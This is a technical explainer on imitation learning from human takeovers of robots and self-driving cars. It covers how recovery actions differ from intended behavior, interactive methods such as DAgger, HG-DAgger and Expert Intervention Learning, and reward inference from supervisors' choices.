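# Learning from human takeovers: recovery behavior and intended behavior

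## What a takeover is, and how recovery differs from intended behavior

Robots and automated cars are often supervised by a person who can take control when something goes wrong. Engineers record these takeovers and train the machine on them, because they come from situations the machine handles badly. This is a form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from a human teacher. But a person who has just taken control is trying to recover from a problem, and their actions can differ greatly from how they want the task done.

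Suppose a car is learning to keep its lane on a country road while a supervisor watches from the driver's seat, hands off the wheel. The car drives well for some minutes, then drifts to the right. As its tires touch the edge line, the supervisor takes over, steers sharply left, brings the car back to the center, straightens it and lets go. The car's computer now holds perhaps three seconds of competent human driving, most of it hard steering and all of it at or near the edge of the lane.

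The intended behavior was for the car to stay in the center from the start, which would have taken almost no steering. The supervisor's actions between grabbing the wheel and releasing it, including the hard steering, are recovery behavior. They made sense only because the car had already left the center.

### The parts of an episode

The episode has four parts. It begins with unassisted driving, in which the car steers itself. The lead-up runs from the first sign of drift until the supervisor grabs the wheel. The recovery follows and ends when the supervisor lets go. At the hand-back, the car resumes steering from a position the supervisor chose.

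Nobody marks the start of the lead-up to a takeover, so engineers have to guess it. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, trained robot arms on assembly and packing tasks and found that their operator took about two seconds to react, or roughly 15 robot actions. They gave the 15 actions before each takeover zero weight in training, reasoning that a person who steps in has just watched the robot do something wrong. They also raised the share of takeover actions to half of the training examples. When they dropped either measure, the robots did worse on both simulated tasks. The two-second figure comes from a single operator, and a driver with hands near the wheel may well react faster.

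Failing to distinguish the parts of a takeover leads to specific mistakes. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) warns that if engineers save only the smooth motion after the takeover, a model may attribute the person's skill to the robot. If they save only the stretch before the failure, the model has no example of how to recover. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot whose grasp starts to slip before a person completes the lift. A learner that credits the success to the whole episode then reinforces the grasp that slipped. Similarly, a car that reaches its destination after a rescue could learn to treat the drift as part of a successful drive. One remedy in that survey is to give the robot's actions before the takeover no credit for the final success.

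Good driving after the hand-back is partly due to the supervisor, who had left the car in the center of the lane. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of two-armed robots on long tasks such as hanging shirts, ends each recording as soon as the person has finished intervening. This is to avoid collecting data on later steps from situations produced by a mixture of human and robot control.

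### What a learner can observe

The lane-edge episode contains four signals. The supervisor took over, so they probably found something on this stretch of road unacceptable. The timing of the takeover narrows the fault down to the seconds before it. The supervisor's steering shows one way out of the situation. The supervisor also did not intervene for several minutes, which is weaker evidence that the driving during that time was good enough.

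These signals can be right or wrong independently of one another. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by describing the supervisor with two separate functions. One gives the probability that the person steps in, given the most recent stretch of behavior, and the other gives the person's actions after stepping in. A supervisor may step in at the right moment and then steer badly, or step in for no good reason and then steer well. The signal from doing nothing comes only from the first function, as the probability that the person does not step in.

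The operator's release of control can carry information too. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator of a robot arm wears a headset that shows the robot's planned motion and keeps updating it during a takeover. The method treats the plans shown during the takeover as rejected, except for the one on display at release, which it treats as approved. This is reasonable if the operator is attentive, but an operator who lets go out of fatigue would produce the same label.

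### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is everything about the situation at one instant that matters for what comes next. For the car, this is its distance from the lane center, its heading and its speed. An *action* is what the car does at that instant, here the angle of the steering wheel. A *policy* is the rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. A *reward* is a number that scores a state or an action. The *value* of a state is the total reward expected from that state onward under a given policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *state distribution* is how often each state occurs under a policy or in a data set.

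Liu and colleagues write the behavior of a supervised robot as a mixture of two policies:

π(a | s) = I(s) · π_H(a | s) + (1 − I(s)) · π_R(a | s)

Here π_H is the human's policy, π_R is the robot's, and I(s) equals 1 where the human takes over and 0 elsewhere. The trouble arises because a recording contains human actions only in states where I(s) is 1, and the robot's policy largely led to those states. For example, the supervisor chose how to steer at the lane edge but did not choose to be there.

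Ordinary demonstrations, by contrast, rarely include recovery. Hu and colleagues found recovery behavior in only 3.68 percent of the episodes in DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. Some methods deliberately collect data from the states that such demonstrations miss. In the DAgger family, for example, an expert supplies actions for states that the learner itself has reached.

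The discussion below relies heavily on the distinction between a good state and a good action. The lane edge is a bad place for a car, so its value is low, but steering back is the best action for a car that is already there. The supervisor's steering is direct evidence that steering back is the best action, but not that the lane edge has low value.

### Copying an action and inferring a reward

A learner can use the recording in two broad ways, which *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2022) calls direct and indirect imitation. In direct imitation, or behavior cloning, the learner fits a policy that gives the recorded actions high probability in the recorded states. In indirect imitation, or inverse reinforcement learning, it looks for a reward that would explain the behavior and then trains a policy to collect that reward. A learner that copies the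 lane-edge episode picks up a rule for steering at the edge. A learner that infers a reward from the episode may conclude that the center is better than the edge, and it could apply that conclusion on a road where no supervisor has steered.

A policy that copies the supervisor also implies a reward, and so an assumption about what the supervisor wants. Suppose the car earns one point for every step on which it does what the supervisor would do in that state, and nothing otherwise. Copying the supervisor perfectly is then the best policy, because it earns a point on every step. Now suppose the recording contains only recoveries, and the car can earn points only in states where the recording has a human action to match. All the points are then near the lane edge, so a program that maximized its points over a whole drive would have reason to go there often.

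Behavior cloning does not plan over whole drives, so it avoids this problem. Methods that turn takeovers into rewards have to guard against it. Teegavarapu and colleagues add a bonus to every step under human control, to encourage the robot to explore in the direction of the correction. They had to exclude the bonus from the estimate of long-run value, because it would otherwise have spread to earlier steps and reinforced the actions that provoked the takeover.

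Comparing actions is another way to score them. Jiang and colleagues pair each motion the operator rejected with the motion the robot then carried out from the same physical state, mostly under the operator's control, and train the policy to favor the second. Because both motions start from the same state, the comparison ranks what to do there but does not assess whether the robot should have been in that state.

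### Clumsiness, random error and changes of mind

It is tempting to treat recovery as one more form of imperfect demonstration. The faults differ, however, and so do the cures.

Recovery differs from intended behavior even when the supervisor recovers well. The best driver, starting at the lane edge, would steer back toward the center, but that steering would be the wrong example to follow when the car is already centered. Clumsy recovery is a separate problem. A supervisor who steers back too hard and swerves into the other lane has acted badly given the car's position, and a better driver would have acted differently from there.

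Real takeovers tend to have both problems. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and compared the estimated value of each person's actions with the value of a strong reference policy's actions in the same states. The takeover actions scored worse than both the reference policy's actions and ordinary human demonstrations. The estimates measure only task success, so they would understate the competence of a person who moved slowly out of caution. Still, the result casts doubt on any method that treats takeover actions as an expert's.

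Random errors are easier to deal with than the difference between recovery and intended behavior. Celemin and colleagues list mistakes and inconsistency among the difficulties of learning from human teachers, but errors that fall equally in both directions average out with more data. Collecting more recoveries doesn't remove the difference, because a thousand recoveries from the lane edge give a very precise estimate of how to steer back from the edge, not of how the driver intended the car to behave before it got there.

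The supervisor may also have grabbed the wheel after deciding to take the next exit. The wheel could move in much the same way, but here the movement does show where the supervisor wants to go, and the earlier driving was not at fault. In a milder version, the supervisor just has another method in mind. In the experiment with eight supervisors, the trained robots often chose different actions from the supervisors, although both succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this to tasks with several good solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or the right. A learner that treated every takeover as proof of an error would be wrong in such cases.

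### Retreating to safety and resuming the task

Suppose a truck is coming the other way and the supervisor brakes and stops on the shoulder instead of steering back to the center. This is also a takeover, and a sensible one, but it would be a very bad example of driving to learn from. A learner that copied it would stop on the shoulder whenever it drifted.

In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) separate protective withdrawals of this kind from demonstrations of how to recover the task, and argue that records should show which of the two the person intended. They also distinguish between being out of immediate danger, being ready to continue, and having resumed the task. Reaching one stage does not guarantee the next. The car on the shoulder has reached only the first stage. It is ready to continue once it is back in its lane with the road clear, and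 it resumes when it drives on. An emergency stop gives the robot even less to copy, because the supervisor halts the machine and shows nothing further. Stopping is also not always safe. Gao and colleagues point out that a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.

Recoveries aimed at the task vary as well. In *Recova* (2026), a system that trains recovery separately from the task itself, a recovery may either restore a workable scene so that the robot can carry on or finish the remaining work directly. Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction based on where the person's motion ends. They call it a recovery segment if it ends in a state that full demonstrations pass through before that point in the task, and a corrective segment if it ends in a state that demonstrations reach only later. Both are recovery behavior in the wider sense, which covers everything between taking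 over and handing back. Their operators first rewind the robot to a familiar state (a recovery segment) and then complete the step (a corrective segment). Hu and colleagues acknowledge that rewinding is a poor way to do the task and may undo progress.

The difference between recovery and intended behavior is hard to see in lane keeping, because the center of the lane is both where the car was before it drifted and where it should be afterward. The point at which the supervisor returns control therefore reveals much about the intended behavior. But when a shirt is half on a hanger, the operator may rewind to a particular point only because it is a convenient place to try again.

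### When recoveries mislead

Under which assumptions, then, do recoveries lead a learner to false conclusions about intended behavior, and when do they merely leave it without evidence?

A cautious learner could conclude from the lane-edge episode only that a car at the edge should steer back. That conclusion is true, and it implies nothing false about how to drive in the center. Errors arise when the learner generalizes further. It might assume that the supervisor chose the whole path, including the edge, and infer that the supervisor prefers edges or hard steering. It might assume that hard steering is as common in good driving as it is in the data. Or its cameras might not distinguish a car at the edge from one near the center, so that it also turns sharply in states where nobody would.

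Something like this does happen in practice. Jiang and colleagues counted recovery motions that robot arms made when nothing had gone wrong. Policies trained on corrections made after an error produced about ten times as many of these motions as policies trained on corrections made before one. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for training on takeovers, found that such training improved recovery but lowered success from ordinary starting states. Yet Hu and colleagues deliberately added recoveries to their training data, and their robots outperformed earlier methods with a tenth of the data collection time. These results are less contradictory than they look, because Hu and colleagues measured how often the robot completed the task, while Jiang and colleagues counted needless motions in successful episodes. A robot can improve on the first measure while getting worse on the second.

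## Which situations takeover data cover

Whether recoveries improve or harm a policy depends a good deal on what else is in the training data. Methods for learning from a supervisor differ mainly in which states they pair with human actions. Some use the states a person reaches while doing the task, and others use the states the learner reaches when it starts to fail.

### Compounding error

In behavior cloning, the training data come from states that a person reaches while doing the task well. A car that learns this way has thousands of examples from the lane center and very few from anywhere else. Its first small steering error puts it slightly off center, where it has fewer examples and is more likely to err again. Each further error leads to states that the data cover less well. This problem, called *compounding error*, was the original reason for collecting human actions in states that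 the learner reaches by itself.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of the learner's policy and J(π*) that of the expert's. Then

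J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The learner has T chances to make its first mistake, so it makes one with probability at most Tε. After that, it may be in states where nothing limits its error rate, and it may incur the full cost on as many as T remaining steps. Multiplying the two gives a bound of T²ε on the extra cost. For a drive of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the extra cost could reach 100, even though the chance of a first mistake is at most 10 percent. Some problems do reach this worst case.

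### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner fits a first policy to the recording.
2. The learner runs its current policy, and the computer records every state it visits.
3. The expert supplies the action they would have taken in each of those states.
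4. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier ones and retrains on the whole set.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In the simplest version, the expert's labels don't affect the car while it is driving. If the car drifts to the lane edge, the expert labels that point "steer back." The expert also labels the moment the drift began "hold straight," whereas a takeover recording has only the car's own mistaken action for that moment.

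With a policy trained on its own states, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over at the next step. The proof compares policies that follow the learner for some number of steps and the expert for the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the total cost only if its action differs from the expert's, and then by at most u. Since the actions differ at rate ε, T such changes add at most uTε on average. If u is 5, the drive of 1,000 steps now has an extra cost of at most 0.5.

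The linear growth depends on several assumptions. The expert must be able to recover quickly from any mistake the learner makes. If one wrong turn sends the car into a ravine, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have, and its simplest version assumes unlimited runs in every round. The learner's class of policies must also contain one that does well on all the states collected over the rounds, because the error of the best policy in the class on those states replaces ε in DAgger's guarantee.

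That last assumption is easy to miss because the two formulas use the same letter for error rates on different states. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, point out that a learner's mistakes can lead to states that need complicated maneuvers, which never occur when a person does the task. The learner's error rate may well be higher in those states. They also construct a class of problems in which ordinary demonstrations lead to the best policy as data accumulate, while DAgger may settle on a worse one.

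Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later proved that behavior cloning can also keep the growth of error linear in the task's length. The learner has to train with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes it for giving the expert's action a low probability. The expert must always act the same way in a given state, the policy class must contain the expert's policy, and the same policy must serve at every step. Under these conditions, no method of querying the expert does better in every case when data is measured in whole recorded runs. When the expert's choices are partly random, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. Training a small network to imitate a human driver from camera images probably violates more than one of the conditions, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from DAgger in practice.

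The answer changes again if we count labels instead of runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyzed a version of DAgger that asks the expert about one state per round. Its guarantee is better than behavior cloning's when C is much smaller than R/μ. Here C is the ratio of the cost of an interactive label to that of a label from an ordinary demonstration, R is the range of the total reward, and μ, like u above, is the reward lost in recovering from one mistake. On several of four simulated walking and running tasks, this version matched or beat behavior cloning with half as many labels. Li and Zhang's cost model does not include takeovers, but they note that a short stretch of human control may cost less than labeling the same states separately.

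### Letting the person decide when to act

DAgger requires a lot of work from human teachers. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second robot task at 20 actions per second needs 600 labels for every run. The person also has to guess each action without feeling its effect. When Laskey and colleagues had ten people teach a robot to separate one object from a cluster, policies trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded 60 percent of the time after 60 runs, compared with 40 percent for DAgger. The labels participants gave afterward were often inconsistent.

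HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger, replaces the labels with takeovers. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) assume that the supervisor considers a certain set of states safe. The learner drives while the car is inside this set. When the car leaves it, the supervisor takes over, brings the car back and returns control. Only the steps under human control join the training data, so the data cover a much smaller set of states than DAgger's.

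Kelly and colleagues trained on ordinary driving as well as recoveries. They began with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving, and each of five rounds added to these at most 2,000 labels from takeovers, so at least half of the final data set came from ordinary driving. The task was to weave past stationary cars on a two-lane road. In a short test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and behavior cloning had one collision and six departures. HG-DAgger's steering was also about 21 percent closer to the human's than DAgger's, measured by the overlap between the distributions of steering angles. Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little data from the real car for statistical significance, but the results give no sign that adding recoveries to a large stock of ordinary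 driving made the car drive as if it were always recovering.

### Letting the robot ask

A supervisor who decides when to take over has to watch the robot constantly. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot instead requests a takeover when a state is novel or risky. It trains several policies on different resamplings of the data and treats a state as novel where their actions disagree. Risk is one minus the estimated chance of reaching the goal from the current state, with later success counting for less. The engineer sets a budget, such as 1 percent of steps, and the program sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that about that share of the states visited so far would exceed each.

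These triggers often select different states than a watching human would. A ring wedged against the side of a peg counts as risky even if the robot has been in that position many times, and an unfamiliar position counts as novel even if a person would see no problem with it. The takeover also ends differently, because the person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and the estimated risk is below its median. The recording may therefore run well past the recovery into normal work.

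On a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 73 of 100 unaided trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behavior cloning. Removing either trigger lowered ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. ThriftyDAgger may have outperformed HG-DAgger because its states were better chosen or because it had more human data. Successful training episodes contained about 44 human actions with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger. On a real robot routing a cable around pegs, where the numbers of human actions were similar, ThriftyDAgger led by only 12 successes to 10 in 15 trials.

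Novelty can be a poor guide to where help is useful. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, plotted where requests for help occurred as a simulated car drove along a straight road with traffic cones and a roadblock. ThriftyDAgger triggered requests along the whole stretch, including places already familiar to the car. The paper's own method, which learns to predict where the car's action will differ from the expert's, triggered them only near the obstacles. In a fuller driving simulator, it reached a success rate of 82 percent, compared with 58 percent for ThriftyDAgger and 61 percent for HG-DAgger. The experts in these tests were trained neural networks, which don't get tired or distracted. HG-DAgger also had only about 900 expert actions to learn from, compared with about 1,900 for the new method, because the comparison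 fixed the total time an expert spent watching or driving.

When the robot requests the takeover, the takeover is no longer evidence that the person disliked what the robot was doing. The person's actions can still be used for behavior cloning, but the timing mostly reflects the robot's thresholds for requesting a takeover.

### Can one policy hold both kinds of behavior?

This selection may seem not to matter, because hard steering at the lane edge and gentle steering at the center occur in different states, so a policy should be able to learn both without conflict.

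This is correct for a policy that is a lookup table with one entry per state. Filling in the entries for the lane edge doesn't change the entries for the center. The proportions in the data don't matter either, provided that every state has some examples and the supervisor always acts the same way in it. A thousand recoveries and ten ordinary drives would then give the same table as ten of each. The driving results of Kelly and colleagues are consistent with this, as is the success of Hu and colleagues in adding recoveries to full demonstrations. Both groups kept plenty of ordinary behavior in the training set.

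Takeover data often lack ordinary states, such as driving at the lane center. Unlike a lookup table, a real policy generalizes across states, so a learner retrained only on recoveries will extrapolate from the lane's edge to its center. Mandlekar and colleagues warn that discarding the robot's own steps can change its behavior substantially between rounds and cause new mistakes. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, keeps those steps and trains the robot to repeat what it did when nobody intervened. In simulated threading and coffee-making tasks, it outperformed other ways of learning from the same takeovers. However, the robot also learns to copy its own errors from just before each takeover. Liu and colleagues later avoided this by giving those steps zero weight.

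Keeping the ordinary steps requires deciding how much they should count. Takeovers are usually a small part of the record, so Mandlekar and colleagues draw equal numbers of human and robot steps for each training batch. If people were in control 5 percent of the time, each human step would get 19 times the weight of a robot step. This weighting is harmless in a lookup table, but it can affect behavior everywhere in a policy that uses the same parameters for every state.

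The mix of training examples matters most clearly when a policy has limited capacity, because the mix determines which states the policy gets wrong. Suppose a driver steers back by 2 degrees when the car is half a meter off center and by 12 degrees when it is a full meter off. A policy that can only steer in proportion to the distance cannot reproduce both. If most of its data come from a full meter off center, it will learn roughly 12 degrees per meter and steer by 6 degrees at half a meter, three times as much as the driver.

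Simple policies can benefit from training on the states they visit themselves. Laskey and colleagues compared DAgger with ordinary demonstrations on 100 random grid worlds, using a simulated expert. With a simple linear classifier, DAgger did better, presumably because a policy that must make errors somewhere does less harm if it fits the states it visits. With deep decision trees, which could represent the expert's policy, the two methods performed about equally. But DAgger labels all the states the learner visits, while takeovers provide labels only for those that alarmed somebody, so a simple policy trained on takeovers alone would fit a small and unusual part of its own driving.

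More capacity doesn't help when the learner cannot see what the person sees. Kelly and colleagues build this into their notation: the human acts on the full state s, but the learner receives only an observation o. If several states produce the same observation, the policy that best fits the data is an average,

π(a | o) = Σ P(s | o) · π_H(a | s)

where the sum runs over those states and P(s | o) is how often each one lies behind the observation *in the training data*. Suppose a dirty camera gives the same image at the lane edge and near the center, and that 90 percent of the recorded examples of this image come from recoveries. The best-fitting policy will then steer hard 90 percent of the time when it receives the image, even if in normal driving the car is nearly always near the center. Collecting more data in the same proportions would only make the learner more certain of the 90 percent.

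Takeover data from a robot arm can contain opposite actions for what looks to the learner like the same state, even when the cameras are clean. An operator who rewinds a failed attempt moves the arm backward through positions that it passes through going forward during normal work. Unless the image shows that the attempt has failed, the learner can't tell the two cases apart.

### Expert Intervention Learning

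*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that also learns from stretches when the supervisor leaves the car alone. A longer journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), adds proofs, a counterexample to HG-DAgger and a test with an inconsistent expert.

The method assumes that the supervisor has a good-enough region G, made up of pairs of states and actions. While the car is in G, the supervisor does nothing, even if they would have driven differently. As soon as it leaves, they take over and bring it back. The learner gives each pair of state s and action a a score Q(s, a), where lower is better, and always picks the action with the lowest score. A fixed threshold B separates good enough from bad. Every recorded step receives at least one of three labels, and each label puts a condition on the score:

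| Label | Steps that receive it | Condition on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | The car's own steps, except the last few before a takeover | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| Bad | The car's last few steps before a takeover and, optionally, the first few human steps | Q(s, a) > B |
| Takeover | Every step under human control | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ |

A human step at the lane edge can be labeled both "bad" and "takeover". Its score is then above the threshold but lower than the score of any other action available there. The method can therefore represent a good action in a bad place, which behavior cloning cannot do.

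Two losses measure how far the scores are from meeting these conditions. The first, ℓ_B, compares scores with the threshold B. It is max(0, Q(s, a) − B) for a good-enough step and max(0, B − Q(s, a)) for a bad one. The second, ℓ_C, applies to human steps and sums max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over all other actions a′. The learner minimizes ℓ_B + λℓ_C on all the data so far, where λ weights ℓ_C, and then drives again. In this framework, HG-DAgger is the same procedure without ℓ_B.

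The guarantee is similar in form to DAgger's. The best policy found in N rounds has a loss no higher than the average over the rounds. That average exceeds the loss of the best single policy in hindsight by an amount that shrinks toward zero as N grows. The argument works for either loss separately or for their sum. With ℓ_B alone, it applies when the supervisor only presses an emergency stop.

Corollary 2, which follows from using ℓ_C alone, is the most important result here for the difference between recovery and intended behavior. A learner trained only on human-controlled steps can become nearly optimal at copying recoveries and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. This is because ℓ_C is an average over steps after the car has left G, so it doesn't depend on how often the car leaves. The loss can be zero whether the car needs rescuing on every drive or once a year.

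The guarantee for the combined loss applies to ℓ_B and ℓ_C as defined above, not to the number of takeovers. Neither loss requires a margin, so a score equal to B for every action in every state would make both losses zero without favoring any action. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a useless policy, and the main support for the method is its experiments.

### A decision problem with two choices

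Spencer and colleagues illustrate Corollary 2 with a small example. The learner starts in state s0 and goes left to s1 or right to s2. At s1 it chooses left or right again, but at s2 it has no further choice. The caption of their diagram describes the numbers on the arrows as costs, but the expert's behavior makes sense only if they are rewards. The route through s2 then gives a reward of 100, going left at s1 gives −10, and going right at s1 gives −50.

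The expert considers a state good enough if its value is at least −9. The best available at s1 is −10, so the expert takes over whenever the learner arrives there and goes left. The four possible policies compare as follows, with a penalty of 1 for each bad step or wrongly copied action:

| Choice at s0 | Choice at s1 | Total reward without help | ℓ_B | ℓ_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | −10 | 2 | 0 |
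| Left | Right | −50 | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first policy has zero ℓ_C because it copies the expert's recovery exactly, even though it needs a takeover on every run. Its ℓ_C would still be zero if the −10 were −10,000 and the −50 were something worse, so ℓ_C alone puts no limit on how bad the policy can be. Adding ℓ_B excludes this policy because the loss then also counts the steps that led to the takeover. The last policy would do the wrong thing at s1, but it has no loss because it never reaches s1.

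The policy here is a lookup table, and the learner sees the state perfectly. The learner has no evidence about s0, and recovery at s1 doesn't conflict with anything there. One ordinary demonstration, in which the expert starts at s0 and goes right, would supply the missing evidence. Kelly and colleagues ran HG-DAgger with 10,000 labels from normal driving, so their learner would probably have had that evidence. The counterexample applies to learning from recoveries alone.

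### The model car

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to follow a path around a sharp right turn without hitting anything. At each moment, the car chose among 64 short candidate paths, scoring them on a few hand-designed features such as curvature and distance to the nearest obstacle. Each learner began with poor settings and a single example run. The learner labeled the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three meters of driving, as bad because the car planned that far ahead.

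| | Human steps until no collisions | All steps until no collisions | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

Jerkiness here measures how quickly the steering angle changes. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with less data, but it weaved, and its jerkiness was about 90 percent above the human driver's, compared with about 18 percent for Expert Intervention Learning. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to a data set made up largely of jerky recoveries. One would expect this kind of error from a learner that treats recovery as normal driving, and it appeared when there was very little data from ordinary driving.

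Behavior cloning produced the smoothest steering of all but never learned to avoid collisions, so smoothness alone is a poor measure of what the supervisor wanted. HG-DAgger kept a little farther from obstacles than Expert Intervention Learning did, which is closer to how the human drove. The supervisor was also instructed to take over for jerky driving as well as for likely collisions, so the timing of the takeovers gave Expert Intervention Learning information about smoothness, which the experiment then used to compare the methods.

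A published review of the conference paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues called the comparison possibly unfair, because HG-DAgger had half as many samples in total and about 30 percent fewer from the human. The journal version partly answers this objection. The sample counts are how many each method needed to reach a policy without collisions, but jerkiness was measured after 24 rounds of 70 steps each, and the weaving was still there after the extra rounds. However, the journal version doesn't report how many human steps each method had received by then, and HG-DAgger probably still had fewer steps to train on, since it discards the car's own steps.

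These early results come from one small car on one corner, with no estimate of how much they would vary across repeated experiments. *FailPoint-X* has since measured the loss of ordinary performance directly. In simulation, with a programmed expert, Expert Intervention Learning also outperformed HG-DAgger, DAgger and behavior cloning on both the turn and a straight hallway. HG-DAgger is the same method without ℓ_B, so the improvement over it in simulation probably comes from the steps without human control.

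In the simulation, Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily the expert took over, comparing five thresholds after 200 steps of driving. A middle setting gave the lowest error and needed the least expert data. An expert who took over at the slightest fault kept the car from reaching varied states, and in the extreme case would have driven all the time, which is behavior cloning. An expert who hardly ever took over provided neither corrections nor demonstrations. The same driver can therefore produce very different data sets depending only on how readily they take over.

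Another test used an inconsistent expert, a neural network playing a simple racing game. The network often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations, so it failed to take over in some bad states and took over in some good ones. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, then plateaued, apparently limited by the expert's inconsistency.

Human supervisors are likely to be inconsistent in similar ways. One reviewer doubted that people would take over as soon as the car left the good-enough region, partly because their idea of good enough shifts as the car improves. Another pointed out that a driver may pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The takeover labels then require going left to score higher than going right in one recording and lower in another, which no single scoring of the two actions can satisfy.

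## What reward can be inferred from a recovery

The scores in Expert Intervention Learning describe which actions a supervisor tolerates and which they prefer, but not why. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer a reward that explains the supervisor's judgments. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this as an advantage over copying actions, because a reward can generalize to new situations. Generalizing also spreads mistakes, because a learner that infers the wrong reward from a recovery will apply it throughout ordinary driving.

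### Recovery as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all human feedback as a choice among options. The learner needs to know the choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done, and which robot trajectory each option stands for. It then assumes that people tend to choose well but not perfectly:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

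Here r(c) is the total reward of the trajectory that option c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β is the person's rationality level. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. If one of two options is better by 1 point, the person picks it 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and 95 percent of the time when β is 3. This model of choice is called the *noisy-rational model*. To learn from a choice, the learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward and multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that reward.

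A takeover involves at least two choices, one of which is whether to intervene at all. The emergency stop is the simplest case because the person can only press the button or do nothing. Jeon and colleagues assume that after a press the robot stays where it is for the rest of the episode, so a press suggests that standing still was better than what the robot was about to do. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, assume instead that the episode ends at the stop, so a press suggests that ending the episode was better than continuing the trajectory. These conclusions are very different on a highway, where a car standing in traffic is also in danger.

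The other choice is how to steer, and the options are the paths the supervisor could drive from the point of takeover. Physical corrections to a moving robot can be modeled the same way, with possible pushes as the options. Jeon and colleagues combine several choices by multiplying their probabilities. They add that the type of feedback is also a choice, because a supervisor who stops the car could have steered it instead and presumably had a reason not to.

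Any penalty that all the options share cancels out of the formula. Suppose the supervisor assigns a penalty of 20 to the car having reached the lane edge. Every path back carries that penalty, so the numerator and each term of the denominator shrink by the same factor, and the probabilities stay the same. The steering therefore gives no evidence of how bad the lane edge is, and the learner has to infer that from the decision to take over or from ordinary driving.

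### Underdetermined but not biased

A data set made up entirely of recoveries need not distort the learner's picture of what the supervisor wants. If the supervisor wants the same things during a recovery as in ordinary driving, and the learner compares each recovery with the options actually available from the state where it began, then adding more recoveries will not bias what the learner infers.

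To see why, take one takeover state s, with real options C_s and true reward r*. Averaged over the supervisor's choices, the log-probability that a candidate reward r gives to what they do is

L_s(r) = Σ P(c | r*, C_s) · log P(c | r, C_s)

By Gibbs' inequality, this average is highest when the two distributions are the same, as they are when r = r*. So no candidate reward has a higher average than the true reward at the lane edge or in any other state, and the same holds when we average over states, whatever their proportions. A learner that sees a thousand recoveries and no ordinary driving will be limited in what it can find out, but the true reward will still be among the best explanations. The learner can even ignore the decision to take over if the supervisor's way of steering back depends only on the state and the reward, though it loses information by doing so.

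The argument fails when no candidate reward is exactly right, because the mix of states then determines which wrong reward fits best, just as it determined which states a simple policy got wrong.

Other rewards can explain the observed behavior as well as the true one does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem of inferring a reward from behavior ill-posed for this reason. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that behavior in one environment determines the reward only up to two kinds of change.

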